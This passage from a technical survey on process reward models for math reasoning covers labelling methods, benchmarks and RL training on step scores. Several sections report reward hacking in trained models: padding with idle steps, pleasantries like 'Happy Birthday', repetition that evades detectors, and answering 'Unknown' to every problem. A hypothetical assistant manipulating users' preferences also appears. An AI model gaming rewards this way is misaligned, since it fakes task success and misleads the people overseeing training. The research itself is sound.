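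In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues compared reward models by sampling 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 problems and having each model pick one. They multiplied the PRM's step probabilities to score each solution. The PRM's choice was right on 78.2 percent of problems, compared with 72.4 percent for an ORM and 69.6 percent for majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates each, the PRM was right on 72.9 percent, the ORM on 63.8 percent and majority voting on 61.3 percent.

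The ORM was trained on about ten times as many solutions, sampled at random, so the two models in the main comparison differed in more than label type. The team therefore ran a controlled comparison, using its large PRM instead of human labellers to supervise much smaller models. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every amount of data when both kinds of model were trained on identical solutions. Outcome labels also worked better when they came from the large PRM instead of an answer check, because the PRM could reject solutions like B.

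An earlier comparison by Uesato and colleagues on grade-school problems found similar accuracy with step and outcome supervision. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference in results to scale, since their own curves also show that a small amount of step supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision. But they graded each chosen solution by its final answer, so none of these figures directly measures how well the PRM judged steps.

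### Labels from sampled completions

Human labelling on this scale is too expensive for most developers. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labellers with a model called a completer. The completer takes the problem and the first t steps and finishes the solution N times. A script then compares the N final answers with the stored one. The soft label for step t is the share of completions that are right. The hard label is 1 if any completion is right and otherwise 0. If three of eight completions are right, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

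The method estimates the step's value from random samples, which is called Monte Carlo estimation. Training then uses cross-entropy loss, much as for an ORM, except that each step has its own label. Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions this way, with eight completions per step from a 7-billion-parameter completer.

Math-Shepherd also checked 160 steps by hand and found that the hard labels were right 86 percent of the time with a 70-billion-parameter completer and four completions per step. Given 256 solutions to each MATH-500 problem from a 70-billion-parameter generator, majority voting chose the right answer for 39.4 percent of problems, an ORM for 40.4 percent and the Math-Shepherd PRM for 44.5 percent. With another generator, with 67 billion parameters, the PRM's lead over voting shrank to 1.6 points.

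Their PRM also outperformed one trained on PRM800K. They suggest this is because their dataset was four times larger and because PRM800K's solutions came from a GPT-4 model and differ from those the PRM had to rank. Automatic labelling avoids that mismatch because a developer can label solutions from the model in use. But it takes considerable compute, since a ten-step solution with eight completions per step requires 80 rollouts.

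*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which labels steps with fewer rollouts. A PRM can be trained on labels up to the first error, so the method looks only for that error, by binary search. It cuts a wrong solution in half and samples rollouts from the midpoint. If any of them reaches the correct answer, the first half is presumably sound and the search moves to the second half. If all fail, the error is probably in the first half. The search keeps halving until one step remains. At eight rollouts per round, a ten-step solution takes three or four rounds, or 24 to 32 rollouts, compared with 80 for checking every step.

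OmegaPRM also keeps the sampled completions in a tree, so a new search can start from any of them. It favours completions that went wrong from a position where the model usually succeeds, which resembles the selection of convincing wrong answers for PRM800K. With the same computing budget, it produced 15 million labelled examples, compared with 200,000 from the exhaustive method.

Luo and colleagues report that the resulting PRM raised a Gemini Pro model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 51 to 69.4 percent. Most of that gain came from sampling 64 solutions, since plain majority voting reached 67.2 percent. Votes weighted by a PRM trained on PRM800K reached 67.6 percent.

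### Why sampled completions mislead

Monte Carlo labels measure value, but developers often use them as if they measured correctness. A strong completer can recover from a wrong step, which then gets a good label. Suppose it recovers only 5 percent of the time. The wrong step gets a hard label of 1 if at least one completion succeeds, which happens 19 percent of the time with four completions and 34 percent with eight. Wang and colleagues found that hard labels became less accurate beyond four completions, which they attributed to such false positives.

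A weak completer causes the opposite error. On a difficult problem, it may succeed only 10 percent of the time even after a good step, so there is a 43 percent chance that all eight completions fail and the step gets a 0. Sampling more completions makes this error less common but makes it more likely that a bad step gets a 1.

Binary search suffers from both errors, since one lucky recovery makes it look for the mistake too late in the solution. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025), a paper on adaptive sampling, points out that giving every step the same number of completions is also inefficient. Eight completions may be plenty for a step from which the completer always succeeds, but when the true success rate is one half, the estimate from eight has a standard error of 0.18.

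Trace errors, where a solution reaches the right answer through wrong steps, are the worst case. Once the solution has reached the answer, the completer has nothing left to solve, so the last step gets a label of 1 even if earlier steps are wrong. Those earlier steps often get good labels too, because the completer can reach the answer by the same coincidence or a similar shortcut.

### ProcessBench and the frequency of trace errors

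*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests step judgements directly. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two sets of mostly Olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A language model redrew the step boundaries in these solutions to make the steps more even. The task is to find the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. Steps after the first error aren't judged, because valid algebra on a wrong number is hard to call right or wrong.

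Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training supplied the reference labels. Each label required three annotators to agree, and if the first three didn't, the team added up to two more. The team discarded the solutions that never got three matching verdicts, about 30 percent of the total, so the benchmark probably leaves out many of the hardest judgements.

Among sampled solutions with the right answer, annotators found a wrong step, as in B, in 3.5 percent on GSM8K, 18.8 percent on MATH, 32.2 percent on OlympiadBench and 51.8 percent on Omni-MATH. These rates come from models released by 2024 and will differ for stronger ones, but they rose with problem difficulty for every model Zheng and colleagues examined.

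The benchmark's main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error and one on solutions without:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two. One PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data approved 95 percent of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4 percent of the errors in the others, so its F1 was 7.7.

### Model judges and consensus labels

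A third source of labels is a general language model that reads a solution and judges whether each step is correct, as a human labeller would. This method needs no completions. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team compared all three sources in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on each. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, labelled the same 860,000 solutions that the Monte Carlo method did. The human labels were 264,000 examples from PRM800K. The table gives best-of-8 accuracy, averaged over seven benchmarks, and the average F1 on ProcessBench.

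| Source of step labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd's data | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model judge, Qwen data | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Released 7B model, consensus labels | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| No reward model, majority vote | 66.2 | – |

On the Qwen data and PRM800K, the two measures rank the label sources in opposite orders. Human labels were the best for finding wrong steps and the worst for best-of-8, though the best-of-8 differences are only about a point. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues attribute the reversal to trace errors. Best-of-N counts a solution like B as a success because its final answer is correct, so a PRM that rightly rejects it may score lower than one that overlooks the flaw. Many earlier studies judged PRMs by best-of-N alone, so their claims about step quality are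 weaker than they look.

Consensus filtering produced the best labels. The team kept a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo method placed the first error at the same step. In a trial on the 860,000 solutions, this removed about 60 percent of the data, but the PRM still found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The two methods make largely different mistakes, so a label they agree on is more reliable than one from either method alone. A judge may miss a subtle error that makes every completion fail, and it may catch a bad step from which completions still reach the right answer. The filter improves precision but discards many disputed cases, which may well be the most instructive.

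Studies disagree on whether soft or hard labels work better, and filtering also affects the comparison. Luo and colleagues found that a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1 percent of steps correctly, compared with 63.3 percent for hard labels, while Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference. The Qwen team also found little difference on unfiltered data, but a clear advantage for hard labels after filtering. Noise in the unfiltered data may hide the difference, and once it is removed, a soft label of 0.375 on a correct step may hurt training. On unfiltered data, the team got its best results with the most lenient rule, labeling a step wrong only if all eight completions failed.

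The source of the labels should also determine how a developer combines step scores into one score for a solution. Multiplying the scores makes sense if each is the probability that a step is correct. A value estimate already takes the earlier steps into account, so multiplying value estimates counts the same information repeatedly. In the Qwen experiments, PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels selected solutions best when using the last step's score, while those trained on human or judge labels did better with the product or the minimum. But using only the last score makes a PRM work much like an ORM. Several public PRMs already behaved similarly, giving their lowest score to the final step in more than 40 percent of solutions.

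Some developers get step labels from formal tools. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the FOVER method labels steps with the solver Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle. These labels are exact, but the reasoning has to be in a form that the tools can check. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a program instead of a learned PRM to check each step during training. It argues that a PRM, because it is learned, brings back the opportunity for reward hacking that answer checks had removed.

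### Scoring progress instead of correctness

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that a PRM should measure progress, which is the advantage defined above, rather than mainly correctness. They reason that a policy may have to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps on its way to an answer.

Setlur and colleagues argue against using value alone in beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the most promising after each step. In one of their examples, a step from a strong position lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while a step from a weaker position raises it by 0.20. Ranking by value keeps the first and drops the second, because value includes the strength of the position before the step. They therefore rank partial solutions by value plus a weighted advantage.

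The advantage depends on which policy's chance of success it measures. This policy is called the prover, and it should differ from the policy that writes the solutions. A very strong prover succeeds from almost anywhere and a very weak one fails from almost anywhere, so in both cases nearly every step has an advantage of about zero. A convenient choice in between is a best-of-K version of the policy that writes the solutions, which makes K attempts and succeeds if any of them does. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the best-of-K policy succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K.

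If a good step raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 0.1 to 0.3, its advantage is 0.20 for a single attempt and 0.42 for best-of-4, but only 0.03 for best-of-32. The last figure is small because best-of-32 would probably have succeeded without the step. In experiments with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32. For a 27-billion-parameter model, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than the model itself.

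Beam search with these scores was over 8 percent more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. Setlur and colleagues also used the scores as a reward in training, which worked better than an outcome reward. They found that with a small labelling budget it is better to sample more solutions, and with a large one to sample more completions per step.

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that several kinds of PRM-guided search failed to beat best-of-N, even though they used much more compute. The PRM's scores poorly predicted the real chance of success and became less reliable as solutions grew longer. Setlur and colleagues had trained their verifiers for the particular models they searched with, which may partly explain their better results.

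Progress is a suitable target if the developer only needs a system that finds right answers. But Lightman and colleagues valued step labels partly because they reward reasoning that people can follow and endorse, and a score that gives B's second step +0.625 doesn't reward that kind of reasoning.

### Training without step labels

All the automatic methods so far need reference answers or a judge's explicit verdicts. Another method derives step scores from outcome labels through log ratios, so it also needs reference answers. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use neither step labels nor reference answers. They start from the probabilities that an ordinary language model assigns to a plus or minus sign after each step.

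For each position j where the first error might be, they insert a plus after every earlier step and a minus after step j. The score of that position is

S(j) = log p⁻ⱼ + Σ_{t<j} log p⁺ₜ

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the model's probabilities for the two signs. If there is no error, the score is the sum of log p⁺ over all steps. Suppose a two-step solution has plus probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. An error at step 1 scores log 0.1, or −2.30. An error at step 2 scores log 0.9 + log 0.7, or −0.46, and no error scores log 0.9 + log 0.3, or −1.31. Step 2 is the most plausible place for the error.

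The main innovation is to score several solutions together in one long text, so that the marked solutions near the beginning serve as examples for the later ones. Reinforcement learning then trains a PRM to propose error positions with high joint scores. This can fail because the score can become very high when every solution has its error at the same position, so the team added a correction. The finished PRM scores solutions one at a time, like any other PRM.

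Built on a general 14-billion-parameter model, this PRM scored 39.8 to 58.3 on the four parts of ProcessBench, averaging 48. Without the training, the same model scored 37 when it judged each solution separately. The PRM's result is well below the best supervised PRMs but above the Monte Carlo PRMs in the table, although the underlying models differ. The method still involves some human influence, because its training solutions came from PRM800K, and Lightman and colleagues had selected most of those with the help of human labels.

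The unsupervised PRM averaged 60.1 percent across three benchmarks when used to pick the best of eight solutions. Nine supervised alternatives, including the Qwen team's released model, scored between 60.0 and 60.8. Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that a PRM can be useful without locating errors precisely. The narrow range also suggests that best-of-8 is not sensitive enough to show whether better step labels matter.

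### Current accuracy at finding wrong steps

Step labels still matter for error detection. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) introduces a training method that improved on a supervised PRM from the same setup by 9.2 percent on ProcessBench. The Qwen team's January 2025 PRM, which had much more step-labelled data, was still the strongest model overall. A PRM trained on guessed step labels scored very low.

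The Qwen team's larger PRM, with 72 billion parameters, has an F1 of 78.3. In the same comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024 not specifically trained as a PRM, scored 87.9 by writing a critique of each solution. Much stronger reasoning models have appeared since, so higher scores are probably possible.

PRMs often miss a wrong step when the final answer is right, which is the weakness that matters most for training and which average scores hide. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues report how often each PRM located the error in the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer and a wrong step. With the four problem sets pooled, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the error in 4 percent of these solutions, and one trained on PRM800K did so in 33 percent. The Qwen team's released models located it in 56 percent with 7 billion parameters and 66 percent with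 72 billion.

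## Training a model on step scores

A PRM's scores can also serve as the reward in training. The results depend on how accurate the scores are and how the trainer combines them.

### The first controlled comparison

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared step and outcome supervision on GSM8K, using a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They measured final-answer error (the share of problems with a wrong answer) and trace error (the share of solutions with a correct answer that had at least one wrong step). For each trained model, two raters checked the steps of 200 solutions with correct answers.

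Training started from one of two models. The few-shot start was the base model with five worked examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned start was a model trained to imitate GSM8K's human-written solutions, which is itself a form of step supervision. Annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 model-written solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels for training a PRM. This dataset was small, so the team started the PRM from the ORM's parameters, which meant the two reward models had much in common.

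The policy learned by expert iteration, which alternates between search and imitation. In the search phase, the policy makes many attempts and a selection rule keeps the best, which are better than its typical output. In the imitation phase, the policy trains on the kept text by ordinary fine-tuning, and the improved policy then searches again. Uesato and colleagues ran five rounds with 96 samples at a time and compared these selection rules:

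- **Answer check:** keep solutions whose final answer is right, as STaR does.
- **ORM:** keep the solution with the highest score out of 96.
- **PRM:** write 96 versions of the next step, keep the one with the highest score and continue from there, for at most 15 steps.

The PRM rule compares only candidates for the same position, so it never adds up scores across steps.

In the table, the lower end of each range counts an error only if both raters marked one, and the upper end counts an error if either did. At test time, every system sampled 96 solutions and chose among them with a reward model, which was the PRM in the last row and the ORM in the others.

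| Start | Selection rule in training | Trace error, % (range) | Final-answer error, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | Answer check | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) | 16.6 |
| Few-shot | ORM | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) | 13.8 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) | 14.8 |
| Fine-tuned | Answer check | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) | 14.2 |
| Fine-tuned | ORM | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) | 12.7 |
| Fine-tuned | PRM | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) | 12.9 |

Uesato and colleagues conclude that low trace error requires step feedback or a reward model that imitates it. They contrast the 12.4 percent in the first row with the PRM's 3.8, but those two systems also had different starting points. Comparing the two few-shot rows is fairer. There, the ORM reduced trace error from 12.4 to 5.5 percent, although the ranges overlap. When training started from the fine-tuned model, using the answer check as the reward worked as well as using the PRM. A fine-tuned model without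 reinforcement learning reached 3.5 percent when the PRM was used to select its answers. So after fine-tuning on human solutions, and with a reward model selecting the output, the choice of training reward made no visible difference to trace error.

It made more difference when the model wrote a single solution, taking the most probable token each time. Final-answer error fell from 41.1 percent after fine-tuning to 35.0 with the answer check, 34.4 with the PRM and 31.2 with the ORM. (The team chose the best of the five rounds by its error on the test problems, so the figures after reinforcement learning are probably a little flattering.)

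Although the ORM was trained only on final answers, its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85 percent of the time and with outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77 percent. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a sound step that comes before a mistake has the outcome label "wrong", and the ORM's input at that step doesn't include the mistake. But the results were similar for final steps alone, where no later mistake is possible. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the ORM than calculating the answer itself, and they warn that this may not hold in other domains.

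### A safety argument for judging steps

Uesato and colleagues also give a reason to supervise steps that is unrelated to accuracy. Outcome rewards can create an incentive to tamper, which means influencing the measurement instead of doing the task. In their hypothetical example, an assistant trained on users' overall satisfaction could raise its reward by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

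If users rate each action on its own merits, a later change in their preferences doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't favour that action for changing their preferences. Developers could instead penalise any tampering they notice, but this would miss the cases nobody detects.

However, people can only score steps if they understand the task. Developers can optimise a chip layout for measured area and power consumption, but judging each design decision takes expert knowledge. Uesato and colleagues also expect the choice between scoring steps and scoring final answers to matter less in mathematics than elsewhere, because wrong steps in mathematics usually lead to wrong answers.

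This argument works only if a step's reward doesn't depend on what happens later. Monte Carlo labels don't meet that condition, since they measure how often a step leads to the right answer. Reinforcement learning normally doesn't meet it either, because it credits each step with the scores of later steps.

### From step scores to a return

If a solution has n steps with scores r₁ to rₙ, the usual return for step t is

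Gₜ = rₜ + γ · rₜ₊₁ + γ² · rₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻ᵗ · rₙ

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later scores less weight, or equal weight if it is 1.

A sum makes sense in a game where every point counts, but a solution with ten sound steps isn't twice as good as one with five. Suppose a solution has a sound step with a score of 0.9 and a wrong one with a score of 0.1. The sum, with γ = 1, is 1.0. If the policy adds five idle steps, such as restatements of the problem, and each scores 0.9, the sum rises to 5.5 although the solution is as wrong as before. Other ways of combining the scores react differently:

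| Combined score | Two steps | With five idle steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.00 | 5.50 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The mean also rewards padding, though less, while the product penalises length even when every step is sound. The minimum doesn't change.

Summing step scores doesn't encourage padding when the scores measure progress, like those of Setlur and colleagues. A step that adds nothing leaves the chance of success unchanged, so it scores zero if the estimates are accurate. If the scores measure correctness instead, a model can raise its total by padding, because a step that adds nothing is usually correct.

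### Crediting only the worst step

DeepSeek-R1's developers listed PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the trouble with training on PRMs to summing the step scores. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score instead. Developers often choose among finished solutions by their lowest step score, so PURE applies the same rule in training as in selection.

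Under PURE, the worst step and every step before it get the worst step's score as their return. Later steps get zero. The trainer can do this without changing the rest of the code by first transforming each score:

r*ᵢ = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

When the temperature T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score, so the sum of the transformed scores is close to the minimum. Cheng and colleagues set T to 0.1. At that value, the five idle steps in the padding example raise the total only from 0.100 to 0.102.

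In one of their training examples, the policy wrote three planning steps and six calculation steps, and the PRM gave negative scores to the wrong calculations. With summed scores, the planning steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and all six calculation steps had negative returns, including one that the PRM had scored at about 0.90. Training on these returns makes planning more likely and calculation less likely. With the transformed scores, all nine returns were negative, and the first wrong step had the lowest.

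In full training runs, summing step scores led to collapse by training step 25. By training step 80, one model's average on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 percent before training to about 30 percent. Adding an answer reward for some of the problems didn't prevent this. The policy had learned to think about problems without solving them. This differs slightly from padding with idle steps, but in both cases the policy accumulates steps that score well.

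With the minimum, training was stable for much longer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3 percent after training on step scores alone and 48.3 percent after training on answer checks alone. Runs with step scores reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30 percent as many training steps. The best result, 53.3 percent, came from step scores on 8,000 problems plus answer checks on about 800 of them. A published model trained with PRIME, an implicit-reward method, averaged 48.9 percent.

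The 53.3 average is high largely because of one small benchmark, AMC23, where the combination reached 82.5 percent accuracy, compared with 60.0 for answer checks alone. On the other four benchmarks, the combination averaged 46.0, compared with 45.3 for answer checks alone. The combination looks more convincing on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, where it was four to five points better than answer checks alone on four of the five benchmarks. All these figures come from the best checkpoint of each run.

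Using the minimum delayed reward hacking but did not stop it. With step scores alone, the number of right answers dropped sharply at training step 270 while the step scores rose. The policy had begun to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. A pleasantry contains no mistakes, and the PRM scores each step from the text up to that point, so it has no information that the solution ends there. Checking answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this failure.

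Even answer checks don't catch repetitive solutions that reach the right answer. In a run that doubled the weight of the step scores, long and highly repetitive solutions with right answers began to appear at training step 361, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried giving such solutions a reward of 0, but the policy produced forms of repetition that their detector missed.

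### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, object to any rule that reduces the step scores to one number per solution, because a single misjudged step can then distort the whole reward. Taking the minimum score is especially vulnerable to this. Their method uses the PRM's step scores as the training signal only when every solution in a group is wrong. If the group contains both right and wrong solutions, the trainer uses ordinary GRPO with the answer check. If every solution is right, there is no reward-driven update.

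Such groups are common. A model with 1.5 billion parameters produced no right answer for 45.6 percent of the MATH problems before training and for 39.9 percent after one pass through the data. On the harder DAPO-MATH set, the share was 82.9 percent before training and 78.2 percent after.

When every solution in a group is wrong, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own score and all later ones. The trainer then computes each step's advantage by subtracting the average of these sums over all steps in the group and dividing by their standard deviation. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages stay the same if a stylistic trick adds the same amount to every sum for a problem or multiplies them all by the same factor. The proof doesn't cover padding, because padding lengthens some solutions and not others.

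Suppose a group contains the two-step solution from the padding example and the same solution with the five idle steps at the start. The sums for the nine steps average 2.3. Four of the idle steps have sums above this average, from 2.8 to 5.5, so training makes them more likely. Both steps of the shorter solution become less likely. The incentive to pad therefore remains with the gate, but only on problems that the policy never solves.

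The experiments also suggest that the gate matters more than how the scores are combined. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy across six benchmarks.

| Training signal | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Answer check, GRPO | 24.8 |
| Answer check, Dr. GRPO (a corrected version of GRPO) | 26.6 |
| Product of step scores, no gate | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores, with gate | 26.7 |
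| Summed step scores, no gate | 21.7 |
| Unsummed step scores, with gate | 25.3 |
| Summed step scores, with gate (VeriGate) | 27.8 |

Training on the product of the step scores worked very badly without the gate, but came within about a point of the full method with it. Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains of about 20 percent for this model and 12 percent for one with 7 billion parameters. In percentage points, the gains over GRPO are 3.0 and 1.6. More than two-thirds of the smaller model's gain came from one benchmark, AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1 to 27.7 percent.

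It is less clear that step scores teach the policy to solve the problems they are meant for. On a set of problems that still had no right answers after a round of GRPO, the answer reward stayed close to zero with every method. VeriGate's solutions did average 0.14 when scored with a second PRM, compared with 0.03 for the model trained on the product. But the PRM that supplied the training rewards scored the model trained on the product higher.

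### Filtering by agreement

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses step scores only to choose which solutions to train on. Its method, PROF, samples more solutions than it needs and scores their steps with a PRM. It keeps the correct solutions with the highest average step scores and the incorrect ones with the lowest. A variant drops incorrect solutions at random. GRPO then trains the model on the remaining solutions, with the answer check as the only reward.

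Suppose the PRM gives solutions A, B, C and D to the pens problem average scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, and the trainer keeps two, A and D. Training then no longer reinforces the nonsensical B or penalises C's correct first step for the mistake that followed. The PRM still influences the policy because its scores determine which examples are used, but a high score can't make a wrong answer a positive example. PROF also lowers the scores of solutions with only one step or too many, which blocks two of the simplest ways to exploit an average.

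Ye and colleagues compared this with a blended reward, which adds the weighted average step score to the answer reward. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy | Answer check only | Blended reward | PROF, random removal of wrong solutions | PROF, both groups filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
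| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

The blended reward did worse than the answer check every time. Solutions grew longer and filled with verbose, repetitive steps, which is the clearest evidence in these studies that policies pad their solutions. The policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, also fell quickly towards zero. When entropy is that low, the solutions in a group are nearly identical, so GRPO has little to compare.

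PROF avoided both problems, though filtering wrong solutions by score slightly hurt the Llama model. PROF needs extra computation to generate and score solutions that it then discards. With equal computation, it was still almost two points better than GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

The filter is fairly coarse. In a sample of 2,000 solutions from that model before training, Anthropic's Claude found flawed reasoning in 26 percent of those with right answers. Removing the lower-scoring half of the solutions with right answers removed 66 percent of the flawed ones, while removing half at random would have removed about 50 percent.

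### Data analysis and deductive reasoning

Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, also successfully used a blended reward to train agents that analyse data by writing code, running it and reading the output. On this task, existing PRMs missed code that ran without an error message but gave a wrong result, and they penalised harmless exploratory mistakes, such as guessing a column's name before looking at the file.

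DataPRM has 4 billion parameters and can run code to check a step before scoring it. It gives 1 to a correct step that moves the solution forward, 0.5 to a mistake that the agent can correct from the feedback, and 0 to a mistake that leads to a dead end. The training reward was half the outcome reward and half the average step score. If the last step's score disagreed with the outcome, the outcome replaced that score.

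A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained on step scores reached 78.73 percent on DABench and 64.84 percent on TableBench, two data-analysis benchmarks, outperforming the same model trained on outcomes alone. With outcome rewards only, entropy fell to about 0.12 after 200 training steps and the reward stopped rising, while with step scores entropy stayed around 0.18 and the reward continued to rise. The chance of solving a problem within three attempts improved only with step scores.

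Other work on data-science agents is less encouraging about process rewards. *GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026) scored agents with automatic checks on their planning, code and results, but did not train them. Typical scores were around 0.6. Asking the agents to maximise the score raised it by at most 0.014, and the models the agents built did worse on hidden test data.

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, built problems that require a model to follow a long chain of price equations or logical rules. Half of the problems lacked a necessary link, and for those the right response was to say that no conclusion follows. On the price problems, all three of the small Qwen models they trained with GRPO learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which is right exactly half the time.

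Liu and colleagues tried many kinds of process reward. They divided solutions into steps by sentence, line or explicit tags. They applied the step reward to the reasoning and the outcome reward to the answer, or mixed the two. The step scores came from a language model acting as judge, from rules that compared intermediate values with the correct ones, or from the policy's entropy. None of these gave a useful signal for any model on either kind of problem. They published no figures for these attempts, so it is hard to tell how close any of them came to working.

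Adding a correct reference solution to every group did work, raising a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 99.3 percent on the price problems. Training on easier problems first raised the same model to 97.1 percent, but this method failed with the smallest model.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Ye and colleagues' blended reward and the DataPRM reward both add an average step score to an outcome reward, yet entropy collapsed with the first and held up with the second. The formula for combining the signals therefore can't be the whole explanation. One likely reason is that the two rewards define a good step differently. DataPRM gives full marks only to steps that advance the solution, so an idle step shouldn't earn them, whereas a PRM that scores only correctness can give full marks to a correct step that makes no progress.

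Another factor is how well the PRM fits the policy's solutions. The blended reward lowered the scores of the two Qwen policies by two to three points and the Llama policy's by eight, and the PRM was trained mainly on Qwen solutions. Using a PRM to choose among candidate solutions can reveal a poor fit before training starts. When Qiu and colleagues used that PRM to choose among data-analysis solutions, accuracy fell from 29.6 to 24.0 percent as the number of candidates grew from 4 to 16. With DataPRM, it rose from 37.1 to 40.9 percent. Passing such a test doesn't guarantee that training will succeed, since the PRM was well suited to Qwen's mathematics solutions and the blended reward failed there too.

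The price problems suggest a different obstacle. Before training, the models solved less than 1 percent of the answerable ones, but they could easily earn half the available reward by answering "Unknown". Faulty step scores are unlikely to be the obstacle, because some of the rewards compared intermediate values directly with the correct ones. A policy that never completes a chain may need to see a finished solution, or start with shorter chains, before step scores help much. That would also fit the near-zero answer rewards on VeriGate's hardest problems, where step scores were the only signal.

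Few of these experiments test whether step scores produce better steps, which was the original reason for using them. Most teams after Uesato and colleagues measured final answers instead. Ye and colleagues had Claude audit solutions with right answers after training, and it found flaws in 8 percent from ordinary GRPO and 6 percent from PROF. The figure before training was 26 percent. The samples differ, but on mathematics the answer check alone may remove most of the flawed reasoning.

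## Reward models that reason before they score

Most of the reward models described so far read a solution and output a number. A generative reward model first writes an analysis of the solution, in which it can redo calculations, and then gives a verdict. Some developers prompt a general-purpose model to do this, an approach called LLM-as-a-judge, while others train a model for the job. *RightDiff* (2026) treats these as two separate families of reward model, but both score in much the same way, so we call both "judges" here.

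### How a written verdict becomes a score

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a model called GenRM to read a problem and a solution, write a critique, and then answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability of the token "Yes" at that point:

score = p(Yes | problem, solution, critique)

A second critique of the same solution may lead to a different verdict, so the team averaged the score over 32 critiques. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 from three critiques would average to 0.4.

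GenRM learned by imitating critiques that Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote with access to a correct solution. The team kept only the critiques whose verdict matched the answer label. In one example, two streaming services cost 10 dollars each before a 20 percent discount, and the solution charged for only one of them. A verifier that outputs only a number gave this solution a score of 0.999. GenRM recalculated the price and gave the solution 0.0015.

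The average gains were smaller. With verifiers trained on grade-school problems, best-of-32 accuracy on college mathematics was 56.1 percent for GenRM and 53.0 percent for the number-only verifier. Accuracy on elementary mathematics was 91.1 and 90.6 percent, respectively. A version of GenRM that answered "Yes" or "No" without a critique did about as well as the number-only verifier or slightly better, so most of the benefit seems to come from writing the critique.

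Writing a critique doesn't remove the blind spot for solution B, though, because the filter would discard any critique that rejected a solution with the right answer.

### Cost and openness to inspection

A number-only reward model needs about as much computation as generating one token. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* lists one comparison in which a generative model took about five times as long per thousand samples, and another in which it generated about 900 tokens per judgement. *RLBFF* (2025) describes its own generative models as about 100 times slower. The extra computation matters most in training, where the judge has to evaluate every rollout. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 32 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge. Using a number-only model to sort the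 candidates, and the judge only for uncertain or important cases, takes less computation.

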